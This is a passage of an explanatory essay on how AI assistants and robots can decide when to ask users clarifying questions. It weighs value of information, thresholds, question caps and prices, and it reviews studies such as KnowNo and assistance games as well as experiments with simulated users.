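Real owners make mistakes. If 15% of answers are wrong, the robot hears a correct "yes" 68% of the time and a wrong one 3% of the time. Following the answer then earns 0.68 × 1 − 0.03 × 10 = 0.38 points. With an error rate of e, following the answer earns 0.8 − 2.8e points, which falls to zero when e is about 29%. Above that rate, a "yes" is too unreliable to justify recycling, so the robot would leave the sheet whatever the owner said.

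A wrong "yes" does more damage than a wrong "no". If the owner approves discarding every sheet they don't need, but also 40% of the sheets they do need, the question is already worthless. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, people approved about 86% of the dangerous ones. An agent with the desk robot's stakes would gain nothing by asking people that careless.

Now suppose that a question costs 0.3 points at a breakpoint and 0.6 in the middle of a paragraph.

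| | Value of the answer | Value minus cost at a breakpoint | Value minus cost mid-paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner is always right | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Owner is wrong 15% of the time | 0.38 | 0.08 | −0.22 |

The robot should ask the reliable owner at either moment, but the less reliable owner only at the breakpoint. If the first question uses up some of the owner's patience and raises the cost of the next one to 0.4 even at a breakpoint, the robot should not ask the less reliable owner about a second, similar sheet.

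An answer is not necessarily most valuable when the robot is least sure. The next table assumes that the owner is always right.

| Chance that recycling is fine | Best choice without asking | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Leave it | 0.50 |
| 80% | Leave it | 0.80 |
| 91% | Either | 0.91 |
| 97% | Recycle it | 0.30 |
| 99% | Recycle it | 0.10 |

Uncertainty sampling would pick the 50% sheet first, although an answer about the 80% sheet is worth more. Without asking, the robot would leave both sheets, and the 80% sheet is more likely to be one it could have recycled. Above 91%, the robot would recycle without asking, so an answer only prevents a mistake that becomes rarer as the probability rises.

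The robot can also reduce the value of asking by making its mistakes easier to undo. If it puts doubtful sheets in a box that the owner empties on Fridays, a wrong decision might lose 1 point instead of 10. Boxing the sheet without asking then earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. A perfect answer would add only 0.2 points, less than the cost of asking even at a breakpoint.

### Doing nothing, asking or acting

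An agent doesn't have to repeat this calculation for every sheet. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz showed how to reduce it to a few probability thresholds. His example, LookOut, read a user's incoming email and estimated the chance that they wanted to schedule something. It could do nothing, ask whether they wanted help, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

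Without the option of asking, there is one threshold. The program should act if the chance that the user wants the action is above

p* = harm / (harm + benefit)

where harm is how much worse acting is than doing nothing if the user doesn't want it, and benefit is how much better it is if they do. For the desk robot, this is 10/(10 + 1), or 91%.

Asking usually turns out better than acting when the user doesn't want the action, and slightly worse when they do, because the question delays it. Asking is therefore best when the probability that the user wants the action falls in a middle range. Below that range, doing nothing is best, and above it, acting is best. The desk robot's range depends on the cost of the question and the reliability of the answer.

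| | Leave the sheet if the chance is below | Recycle it if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, question costs 0.3 | 30% | 97% |
| Always right, question costs 0.6 | 60% | 94% |
| Wrong 15% of the time, question costs 0.3 | 77% | 95% |
| Wrong 15% of the time, question costs 0.6 | 89% | 91% |

When the owner is busy, the range in which the robot asks narrows at both ends. The robot leaves more sheets on the desk, but it also recycles some that it would have asked about at a quieter moment. A designer might not want the robot to take more risks with the owner's papers just because the owner is concentrating. The robot can avoid this by waiting for a breakpoint to ask, as long as the sheet can wait.

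Attention affected LookOut differently, because an unwanted calendar window is an interruption. Horvitz explains that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is more absorbed in another task, which raises the threshold for acting. A larger screen lowers the threshold because the window covers less of the user's work. Being in a hurry also lowers it, because the user loses more if they don't get the help they want.

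LookOut's users could set the value of each outcome or choose the two thresholds directly. Setting thresholds is probably easier, but a threshold chosen on a quiet morning would be wrong for a busy afternoon unless the program adjusted it. LookOut also delayed its offers to give users time to read the message, and it waited longer for longer messages. When it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it could show the whole week instead of guessing. Horvitz's paper describes the design but doesn't test whether it served users better than a simpler rule.

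### Looking more than one question ahead

The calculations so far treat each question as if it were the last, which can stop a robot from asking when it should. Suppose the sheet is safe to recycle only if the owner has both copied the figures elsewhere and finished the report they were for. If each is 89.4% likely and the two are independent, the chance that both are true is about 80%.

The robot considers asking "Have you copied these figures?" It would leave the sheet if the answer were "no", and also if it were "yes", because a "yes" would raise the chance that recycling is fine only to 89.4%, below the 91% threshold. The answer seems worthless by itself, but combined with the answer to a second question it is worth 0.8 points. If the first question costs 0.3 points and the second 0.4, and the robot asks the second only after a "yes", the expected cost is about 0.66 points. Asking is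 worthwhile, but a robot that looks only one question ahead would never ask the first one.

Here the robot could ask both things at once: "Have you copied these figures and finished the report?" A "no" would normally be ambiguous, but in this case the robot would leave the sheet whichever part the "no" referred to.

A robot that looks only one question ahead can also ask too soon. Suppose it could ask a question worth 0.38 points now and another worth 0.45 in a few minutes. The first question it asks costs 0.3, and the next costs 0.4 because the owner has less patience left. Asking both gains 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13 points, while skipping the first and asking only the second gains 0.45 − 0.3 = 0.15.

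An agent that considers only its current task undervalues learning queries the most, because most of their value comes later. If one answer about pencilled notes settled what to do with all twelve doubtful sheets, and had the same 80% chance of being "yes", it would be worth 9.6 points, enough to justify interrupting the owner mid-paragraph. A robot that counted only the sheet in its hand would value the same answer at 0.8 points.

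Planning further ahead takes much more computation, because the robot has to consider what it would do after every possible series of answers. The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which describes a series of decisions made while some relevant facts are hidden. *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning* uses one to decide whom to ask for labels when people can refuse, make mistakes and charge different amounts. At each step, the agent estimates which of its labels are correct, so it can consider how one answer would affect later questions.

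### A cap or a price

An interruption budget and a penalty per question can lead to the same choices. Suppose the answers about five sheets are worth 0.8, 0.6, 0.38, 0.2 and 0.1 points. A robot allowed two questions should ask about the first two sheets. A robot that loses 0.5 points per question should ask about the same two, as it should with any penalty between 0.38 and 0.6. Economists call the penalty that corresponds to a limit its shadow price, which rises as the limit tightens.

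The equivalence is exact here because the robot knows all five values in advance and the answers don't affect one another. A robot that finds the sheets one by one has to decide whether to ask about the current sheet or save the question for a better use. With a budget of two, it should be choosy early in the morning and less so towards the end, when an unused question will soon be worthless. In effect, the cap sets a minimum value for a question to be worth asking, which changes with the number of questions and the amount of work left.

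A fixed cap on questions and a fixed cost per question also differ in how they handle busy and quiet days. On a day with ten important decisions, a robot capped at two questions must guess on the other eight, while a robot with only a fixed cost can ask about all ten. On a day with only trivial decisions, a robot with a cap but no cost may ask its two questions anyway. A cost that rises with each question is a compromise. If the first question costs 0.3 and each further one costs 0.1 more, the robot will ask at most five questions worth 0.8 each, because the sixth would cost 0.8 and gain nothing.

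*Selective Supervision* (Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu, 2007) describes a program that asked for labels as it learned to sort one person's voicemail, for example by whether the caller was personally close to them. The cost of a question was the cost of labelling a message, which was one cent per second of the message because someone had to listen to it. A wrong classification cost $10. For each unlabelled message, the program estimated how much a label would reduce the total cost of errors, subtracted the cost of the label, and asked about the message with the highest result. It could stop when no message had a positive result, but the researchers warn that this might be too early, because several labels together can be worthwhile when no single one is.

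They tested the method on 207 messages against other ways of choosing which to label. The table shows the averages after the program had chosen 20 messages.

| | Accuracy, best value | Accuracy, random choice | Total cost, best value | Total cost, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the caller close? | 72.9% | 67.8% | $519 | $635 |
| Is it a mobile phone? | 66.9% | 63.0% | $632 | $728 |
| Is it urgent? | 53.2% | 53.2% | $900 | $913 |

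The method clearly helped with the first two questions but not with urgency, which the program could hardly detect. The results are better evidence for how the method chose questions than for how it weighed their cost. In the first row, errors on the unlabelled messages account for roughly $500 of the $519, so the labels cost very little. At these prices, almost any label that reduced errors was worth buying. The labeller had also agreed to listen to messages, so the price didn't need to cover an interruption. The priced versions of BusyBody a year later came closer to the desk robot's problem, because they questioned people at work.

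Donmez and Carbonell instead worked within a budget, trying to get the most useful set of labels from people who might refuse to answer or be wrong. Whom to ask can depend on how tight the budget is. For example, the desk robot might have to choose between its busy owner and a colleague at the next desk who knows the project.

| | Owner | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an answer | 100% | 70% |
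| Answers that are wrong | 0% | 15% |
| Value of asking | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Cost of asking | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Value minus cost | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Total value from a budget of 1.2 points | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The owner is the better choice for a single sheet. But if the robot has a dozen sheets and can use only 1.2 points on questions, it could ask the owner about two sheets or the colleague about eight, and the colleague's answers would be more valuable in total. This assumes that a refusal uses as many points as an answer and that the eighth question bothers the colleague no more than the first.

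### Asking without a price

With KnowNo, a method from *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), the designer chooses how often the robot must succeed, and the robot asks as often as that requires, without assigning a cost to each question. For example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model lists four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model scores each option from 0 to 1.

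The scores may be overconfident, so the researchers first run the model on 400 practice situations with known right answers. To aim for a success rate of 85%, they find a cut-off that the right option's score reaches in slightly more than 85% of these situations. On a new task, the robot keeps every option whose score reaches the cut-off. It acts if only one remains and asks the person to choose if there are several. This technique, called conformal prediction, guarantees the success rate with high confidence if the new tasks resemble the practice ones, people answer correctly, and the robot can carry out the chosen step.

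In an office kitchen, a robot with this method chose a correct plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of tasks. Without help, it chose correctly 62% of the time. A simpler method that added up the model's scores also reached 87% but asked in 81% of tasks. When the researchers replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was worse at choosing between the options, the robot would have had to ask in 86% of tasks to meet the same target.

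In 100 kitchen tasks, the robot asked 67 questions and avoided about 25 wrong plans, or roughly one for every 2.7 questions. The designer never sets a trade-off between the two, but these figures imply that the questions were worth asking on average only if a wrong plan was at least 2.7 times as bad as an interruption. Putting a metal bowl in a microwave is easily that bad, but putting an apple in the wrong bin may not be.

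The target treats all failures as equally bad. Suppose the desk robot gives "recycle" a score of 0.8 and "leave" 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.25, only "recycle" remains, and the robot recycles the sheet without asking, at an expected loss of 1.2 points. With a cut-off of 0.15, it asks, but it would also ask about a takeaway menu with the same scores. It would do so whether the owner was writing or drinking coffee. A designer could set a stricter target for risky tasks, but the method doesn't determine how strict it should be.

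The method aims to keep down the average number of options the robot offers, rather than the number of interruptions. Choosing from four options may take longer than choosing from two, but either choice interrupts the owner. Ren and colleagues suggest changing the method to minimise interruptions. They also acknowledge that the method doesn't allow for human error. If people gave wrong answers to 15% of the kitchen robot's questions, its success rate could fall by up to 10 percentage points.

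Still, KnowNo has an advantage over a robot that relies on the value of information. If the desk robot wrongly estimated a 98% chance that recycling was fine, it would value an answer at only 0.2 points and recycle the sheet without asking. KnowNo's guarantee holds even when the model's scores are badly wrong, because the method uses practice situations to measure how far to trust them. A designer could combine the two approaches by using practice situations to correct the robot's probabilities, then weighing the corrected probabilities against the stakes and the cost of asking.

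### Learning the price from people's ratings

A robot can also estimate the cost of a question from ratings of similar questions. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) does this for a robot arm that feeds people who can't feed themselves. The robot can pierce food with a fork in six ways, but may be unable to predict which will work on a new food. It can try one or ask the person which to use.

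The researchers measured how much work the questions were in an online study with 14 people with mobility limitations, 3 occupational therapists who restricted their own movements, and 89 other people. A simulated robot interrupted them every minute or two, sometimes while they were adding numbers or transcribing a video. Its questions ranged from naming a food to explaining why the robot had failed to pick it up. After each question, people rated their workload on items adapted from NASA-TLX. The researchers used the ratings to train a model that predicts workload from the recent questions, their difficulty and what else the person is doing. The model learns the effect of earlier questions from data, unlike Cheng's bother formula, which uses constants.

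The robot asks if

(optimistic estimate for the second-best action) − (pessimistic estimate for the best) > w × predicted workload

where w sets how much workload matters. Suppose the robot thinks its best action works 70% of the time and the next best 60%, but either figure could be out by 20 points. The left side is then 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the robot asks if the weighted workload is lower than that. Once it has enough experience to narrow the uncertainty to 5 points, the left side is 0.65 − 0.65 = 0, and it stops asking. This is a worst-case gap and not an expected gain, so the robot may ask about differences that are unlikely to matter.

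The researchers simulated the robot with three versions of the workload model. The table shows a combined score that rewards successful bites and penalises rising workload.

| Workload model trained on | Never ask | Always ask | Ask selectively | Share of foods asked about, selective robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without limitations | 0.354 | 0.591 | 0.593 | 87% |
| People with limitations and therapists | 0.354 | 0.359 | 0.342 | 33% |
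| Both groups | 0.343 | 0.359 | 0.376 | 67% |

Selective asking never clearly beat the better of the two simple policies. The differences were tiny compared with the variation between runs, and there were only three runs of each. The estimated burden of a question also depended heavily on whose ratings the model had learned from. Average workload in the online study was 0.40 for people with limitations and the therapists, and 0.36 for the others, yet the selective robot asked about 33% of foods with one model and 87% with the other.

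The trial with a real robot was more encouraging. Nineteen people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis, used it to pick up banana, carrot and cantaloupe. Selective asking was 26% more successful than never asking, and it raised workload 47% less than always asking. In most trials, the robot asked only about the banana, which is soft and needs a tilted fork. But nobody had another task to do, so the trial couldn't show whether the robot would ask a busy person fewer questions. The participant with multiple sclerosis gave low workload ratings whichever method the robot used, perhaps because this person often asked others for help in daily life and was used to giving instructions.

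### When the person's cost is the agent's cost

All these methods treat the cost of a question as a number that a designer adds to the robot's own goal. In an assistance game, the cost is part of the goal from the start. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as a game in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows at first what the reward depends on. Both try to maximise

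expected total of γᵗ⁻¹ R(s, a_person, a_assistant; θ)

where R is the reward at step t, s is the current situation, θ stands for what the person wants, and γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. The assistant has to choose its actions without seeing θ, but it can learn about θ from what the person does.

A question in this game is an action, like lifting a sheet or opening a drawer. It draws the owner's attention, and the reply changes the assistant's beliefs about θ. If the owner dislikes losing their place in a paragraph, a question that makes them lose it lowers R equally for the owner and the assistant. The designer doesn't need a separate rule for when to ask, because the best plan already includes any questions worth asking.

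Shah and colleagues' *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) compared this with first learning what a person wants and then acting on it. An assistant that can mix questions with work has reason to ask only about preferences that affect the current task, and to keep its options open until it knows more. The desk robot could clear the mugs and pens while it waited for a breakpoint, and never ask about the filing cabinet. Laidlaw and colleagues also cite a proof by Shah's team that, if the person's way of behaving is fixed, finding the assistant's best response is the same as solving a POMDP. Finding that response therefore requires the heavy computation of planning several questions ahead.

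Until recently, researchers had solved only very small assistance games, with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for a game based on Minecraft, in which a player builds a house and the assistant can't see the design in advance. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs. With a simulated player, the assistant raised the share of the house completed from 71% to 80% and cut the player's building actions from 200 to 158. Real players also needed fewer actions with its help.

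This assistant could only move, place blocks and break them, so it never asked a question in words. It learned by watching the player and sometimes by making mistakes. In one case it built the walls too high, then removed the other extra blocks after the player broke one. Acting first and accepting correction makes sense when a wrong block loses 1 point and a right one gains 1, but it would be a poor way to find out which papers to recycle. The game's reward counted only progress on the house, so the experiment didn't test how an assistant would weigh progress against annoying the player.

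In a full assistance game, how much the person minds questions is part of θ, so the assistant has to learn that too. Suppose the owner is equally likely to be tolerant or irritable, and each question costs 0.1 points with a tolerant owner and 0.9 with an irritable one. The expected cost is 0.5. If 15% of the owner's answers are wrong, an answer about one sheet is worth 0.38, so on its own, the question loses 0.12 on average. But if the owner's reaction shows which type they are, the robot can ask a tolerant owner about the other eleven sheets and gain 0.28 on each, or 3.08 in all. There is a 50% chance that the owner is tolerant, so the first question has an expected gain of about 1.4 points.

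A robot that started out convinced that its owner was irritable would never ask, so it would never find out that it was wrong. A robot that did ask could misread the owner's reaction. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what a robot should infer from an action depends on the person's whole way of behaving, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else. If an owner who snaps at everyone when annoyed answers calmly, they probably don't mind the question, but the same calm answer from a very polite owner reveals little. Any method that learns the cost of a question from people's reactions needs a good model of how they react, and Laidlaw and colleagues identify the need for accurate models of people as one of the main obstacles to using assistance games.

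The shared reward also reflects only the interests of the person the assistant serves. It leaves out those of a colleague at the next desk or a stranger at the lift, unless the owner cares about them. An assistant that maximised only its owner's reward could therefore conclude that it should always interrupt someone other than its owner.

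## Do agents that limit or price their questions do better in tests?

Researchers have tried both a price per question and a cap on questions with assistants built on language models. Caps saved much of the user's attention but modestly reduced task success. Prices worked well in some tests and badly in another, at least partly because of how the assistant in that test estimated the value of an answer. Most of this evidence comes from users simulated by other language models, and simulated users don't get tired of questions.

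### Letting a language model estimate the value of an answer

To decide whether to ask a question, an assistant needs to estimate how likely each possible user goal is. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) get these estimates by prompting a language model, which also proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers. For each question, the model predicts how a user with each goal would reply, then re-estimates the probabilities given each reply. The assistant then applies the value-of-information rule. It asks the question whose expected benefit most exceeds the penalty for asking it, or acts if no question's benefit exceeds its penalty.

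They tested this on four tasks: guessing which of 100 animals someone had in mind, diagnosing one of 15 medical conditions, predicting which of three flights a traveller would choose, and buying a product from a vague request. Correctly guessing the animal earned 1 point, and a correct diagnosis earned 10.

The difference in stakes changed how long the assistant using the value of information kept asking. In one animal game, with a 0.05-point penalty per question, it stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca. An assistant that kept asking until it was 90% confident took 17 questions to reach the same answer. In one diagnosis, the confidence-based assistant stopped after nine questions and wrongly chose irritable bowel syndrome, while the one using the value of information asked 13 and correctly identified constipation.

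Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and stopping at a set level of confidence, both of which needed a different setting for each task and price. The 18 must include near-ties, because the paper's tables show the method clearly behind in two conditions and slightly behind in three more. The two clear losses came at the highest prices, with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the animal and diagnosis tasks.

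| Price per question | Best alternative | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 (no questions) | −0.96 |

An assistant with accurate estimates should not do worse on average than one that asks nothing, because it would ask only when it expected to gain. This one probably overestimated the value of the answers, which does little harm when the penalty for asking is small.

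The researchers chose the penalties for asking questions themselves and kept them fixed throughout each conversation. At 0.05 points per question, 200 questions cancel out the reward for a correct diagnosis, and 20 cancel out the reward for correctly identifying an animal. The experiments therefore show that an assistant can respond sensibly to a small penalty, but not how large the penalty should be.

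### Capping the number of questions

Zhang and colleagues limited the number of questions and also measured how demanding each one was. In their attention cost, every question costs 1 unit, plus up to 1 for reading effort and up to 1 for being avoidable:

attention cost = Σ [1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)]

Here r is the question's readability out of 20 and v is its value out of 10, both scored by a language model. A question that scores 16 for readability and 8 for value costs 1.4 units. An equally readable question about something the user has already said might score 1 for value and cost 2.1 units.

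To check this measure, two annotators read 60 pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they judged one conversation more tiring, it was the one with the higher attention cost 75% of the time. The value score alone matched their judgments almost as often (74%), while reading effort alone was not clearly better than chance (57%). Needless questions may therefore be more tiring than badly worded ones, although the paired conversations differed little in reading effort. The researchers picked pairs with a clear difference in attention cost, so agreement would probably be lower for ordinary pairs. The annotators also only read the conversations, without having to answer the questions.

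The main test ran eight models on shopping tasks and on customer service tasks in retail, airlines and telecom. The simulated users began with a vague request and gave details only when asked. Each agent had a limit of one, two or three questions, after which the system blocked any more and told it to carry on with what it knew. Exchanges that company policy required, such as identity checks, did not count towards the limit.

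| | No questions | One | Two | Three | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward (0 to 100) | 35.4 | 42.3 | 45.4 | 46.6 | 49.4 |
| Share of unlimited reward | 72% | 86% | 92% | 94% | 100% |
| Share of the gain from asking | 0% | 49% | 71% | 80% | 100% |
| Attention cost saved | 100% | 73% | 52% | 36% | – |
| Saving if required exchanges also count | – | 38% | 27% | 17% | – |

Agents earned 72% of the reward without asking anything, which makes keeping 86% to 94% of it less impressive. With a single question, they kept only about half of what asking added. The savings also look smaller to customers, who still have to deal with the required exchanges, which averaged more than three per session.

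Agents could put several questions into one message, and they did so more often under a tight cap (64% of messages with a cap of one, against 53% with no limit). Even so, a cap of one cut the number of separate questions by 68%, almost as much as the number of messages (70%).

Some models gained far more from their questions than others. On the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 questions and scored 5.5 points higher than when it asked none, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9 points. The cap should also depend on the task. In a separate research task, the user had 2 to 20 clues that the agent needed. Caps of one to eight questions reduced the attention cost by only 16% and lowered the reward by 3.1 points.

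Telling agents to ask sparingly worked less well than capping their questions. When Zhang and colleagues used the instruction alone, attention cost fell by 16% and reward fell by 2.4 points. A developer who relies on such an instruction therefore needs to check how often the agent still asks.

### When is a cap worth it?

The break-even valuation is the reward an agent loses under a cap divided by the attention cost it saves. With three questions, agents lost 2.8 points and saved 1.58 units, which gives a break-even valuation of about 1.8 points per unit. A user is better off with the cap only if they would give up more than that to avoid one unit of attention cost.

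In customer service, one point is roughly a one-percentage-point better chance of getting the job done. If fixing a booking is worth $100 to a customer, 1.8 points are worth $1.80, far more than the 11 cents of working time that a question cost in the earlier wage calculation. At that rate, the cap would be worthwhile only for tasks worth less than about $6. For more valuable tasks, the case for a cap depends on annoyance, fatigue and customers who leave, which a wage doesn't measure.

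### Reviewing a question before asking it

An agent limited to one question can still waste it, so Zhang and colleagues added a memory-guided review. Before the agent asks an optional question, a second call to the same model compares the question with a memory of the user's exact replies and a summary of the agent's findings. The review can approve the question, replace it with a better one, or block it because the agent already has the answer or can look it up.

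Under the same caps, the review cut attention cost by another 13% and reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions with low value scores but only 5% of those with high scores. Without the memory, it removed high-scoring and low-scoring questions about equally. In telecom sessions with GPT-6-Astra, the rate of repeated questions about the customer's phone line was 36% without the memory and 1% with it.

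The drop in the number of questions is more certain than the improvement in their quality. When a model from another company scored a sample of the questions, the gain was small and could have been due to chance. The review also added about eight seconds of model time per session, so users may wait longer even though they are asked fewer questions.

In the shopping task, the review blocked too many questions because it treated the options on a product page as the shopper's preferences. For example, it could block a question about waist size because the page listed the available sizes. As a result, the agent asked no questions in 27% of sessions, compared with 11% under a cap alone. Requiring the review to give a specific reason for each block raised reward by 5.2 points in a test with three models. But in development tests the same change seemed to lower reward in retail, so the researchers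 used it only for shopping.

Shoppers had about seven unstated requirements each, and agents learned only 31% of them even with no limit on questions. On this task, failing to ask useful questions was a bigger problem than asking useless ones.

### Why one test of pricing failed

Zhang and colleagues also tested a gate, adapted from Dong and colleagues' method, that let a question through only if its estimated value was high enough. Compared with no limit, the gate raised average attention cost in customer service from 29.5 to 30.7 (on a rescaled version of the cost) and lowered reward from 49.4 to 47.4.

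The higher attention cost doesn't by itself contradict the earlier results. The original method aims for the best score after subtracting a penalty for each question, which may mean asking more of them. In its shopping test with GPT-4.1, the method asked 1.7 questions on average with a penalty of 0.05 per question, while the same model asked 0.9 when it decided for itself whether to ask. The drop in reward is harder to reconcile with the earlier results.

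The gate had several loopholes. It checked clarifying questions but not suggestions or optional confirmations, and in customer service it let a question through after rejecting two revisions. Closing the loopholes and raising the threshold reduced the number of questions from 3.4 per session to 1.7, or to 0.4 at the strictest setting, but agents with a simple cap still scored 3 to 4 points more for the same attention cost. Agents with both the gate and a cap asked as many questions as agents with only the cap, but scored 4.6 points less at equal attention cost. The loopholes can therefore explain why the gate didn't reduce the number of questions, but not why the questions it let through were poor.

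A more important difference is probably that the original method values an answer by how much it should improve the final choice, while the adapted gate valued it by how much it should raise the probability of the most likely interpretation of the user's needs. The gate required an expected rise of about 27 percentage points. Asking whether milk is for coffee or cereal could reveal a lot about a shopper's needs without changing which carton to buy. Among the questions the gate approved, its estimates did not correlate with the questions' value scores.

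*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared these two measures within one system. The assistant answered ambiguous questions and valued each clarifying question by how much it expected the reply to improve its answer. When the researchers changed it to value clarifying questions by how much they reduced uncertainty, its answers were almost as accurate, but it asked considerably more of them. This supports the idea that measuring uncertainty leads to extra questions, but doesn't explain why the customer-service agents also lost reward.

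Another possible reason is that the gate had to generate its own list of at most five things a customer might want, whereas the animals and diseases came from a complete list. If the customer's real wish is missing from the list, even a correct calculation can lead to a useless question. Nobody has tested how much this contributed.

Pricing questions can work in more open-ended tasks. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant that had to cook in a simulated kitchen while respecting a user's unstated preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's unstated preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many.

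When users could correct its answers, the assistant asked fewer questions and relied more on their corrections, and the total number of questions and corrections fell. The other methods tested did not adjust in this way.

### Training a model to respond to a price

Stating a price in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a small model, Gemma 2 9B, to do so. One copy played the user and another the assistant, which saw a price per question and a price per word of its answer. Its reward was

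accuracy (0 to 100) − price per question × questions − price per word × words

When a user asked how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, the assistant could guess, ask whether the user meant the men's or women's team, or answer for both. The researchers generated many conversations at each combination of penalties, found which sequence of actions scored highest on average, and trained the assistant on the best examples of that sequence. The table shows how often the trained assistant and two larger models without this training asked a clarifying question.

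| Price per question | 0 | 2 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, price in the prompt | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, price in the prompt | 34% | 30% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 55% | 43% | 18% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the price of a question rose. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, without special training, so current models may do better still. The trained model also responded sensibly to prices that were not used in its training. But someone still has to set the price, and the researchers left the problem of learning it from users' behaviour to future work.

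More reasoning does not necessarily help a model decide when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at higher reasoning settings, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to work on its answer.

Other training methods reward good questions instead of setting an explicit penalty for each one. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards a model for both the timing and the content of its questions, and reports more successful tasks with shorter conversations. The method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a clarification by how much it helps a separate model predict the right answer, and adds a bonus only if the request was ambiguous. It trains with a simulated user who knows exactly what they want and never loses patience, so a model can learn which questions are informative without learning which ones people would resent.

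### Users who never lose patience

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced simulated customers with 451 people on 165 retail and airline tasks. The tasks came from τ-bench, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues adapted. An agent running on GPT-5.2 succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

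Simulated customers tended to give all the details at the start and to cooperate when the agent made mistakes. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages. Some people objected to what the agent did, with remarks such as "This is ridiculous". The people were crowd workers playing a role, so customers with real problems may be less patient.

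Zhang and colleagues removed one of these differences by having their simulated users withhold details until asked, which changed some of the results. With GPT-6-Astra and a cap of one question, the memory-guided review raised reward by 11.7 points with these users but lowered it by 2.5 points with users who followed the benchmark's original instructions. The caps saved attention with both kinds of user, so that finding is more reliable.

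*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the model that plays the user could shift an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, more than the reward lost under any of the caps. Comparing two policies with the same simulated user removes some of this error, but not if real people would react differently to the two policies. The paper also compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that the simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones.

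More realistic simulated users could help, but realism is difficult to judge. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes research in which user models trained on real conversations made assistants look much less capable. Zhou and colleagues also found lower success with user models specially trained to imitate people, but attribute this to those models' trouble following the role-play instructions.

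The success scores are imperfect too. People judged 71% of the conversations that failed the benchmark's automatic check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. If an agent keeps 94% of its reward under a cap, the share of satisfied customers it keeps may therefore be different.

The most serious omission for a test of question limits is that simulated users don't leave. Some of the real shoppers in the earlier product search stopped because they were tired of answering. Suppose each optional question makes 4% of the remaining customers give up, and their tasks then fail. On the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 earned about 24 points without asking and 29 with its 5.7 questions. If it asked those questions, only 79% of customers would stay to the end and its reward would fall to about 23, so it would do better to ask nothing. GPT-6-Astra, which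 earned 49 points without asking and 81 with its 1.6 questions, would still earn about 76.
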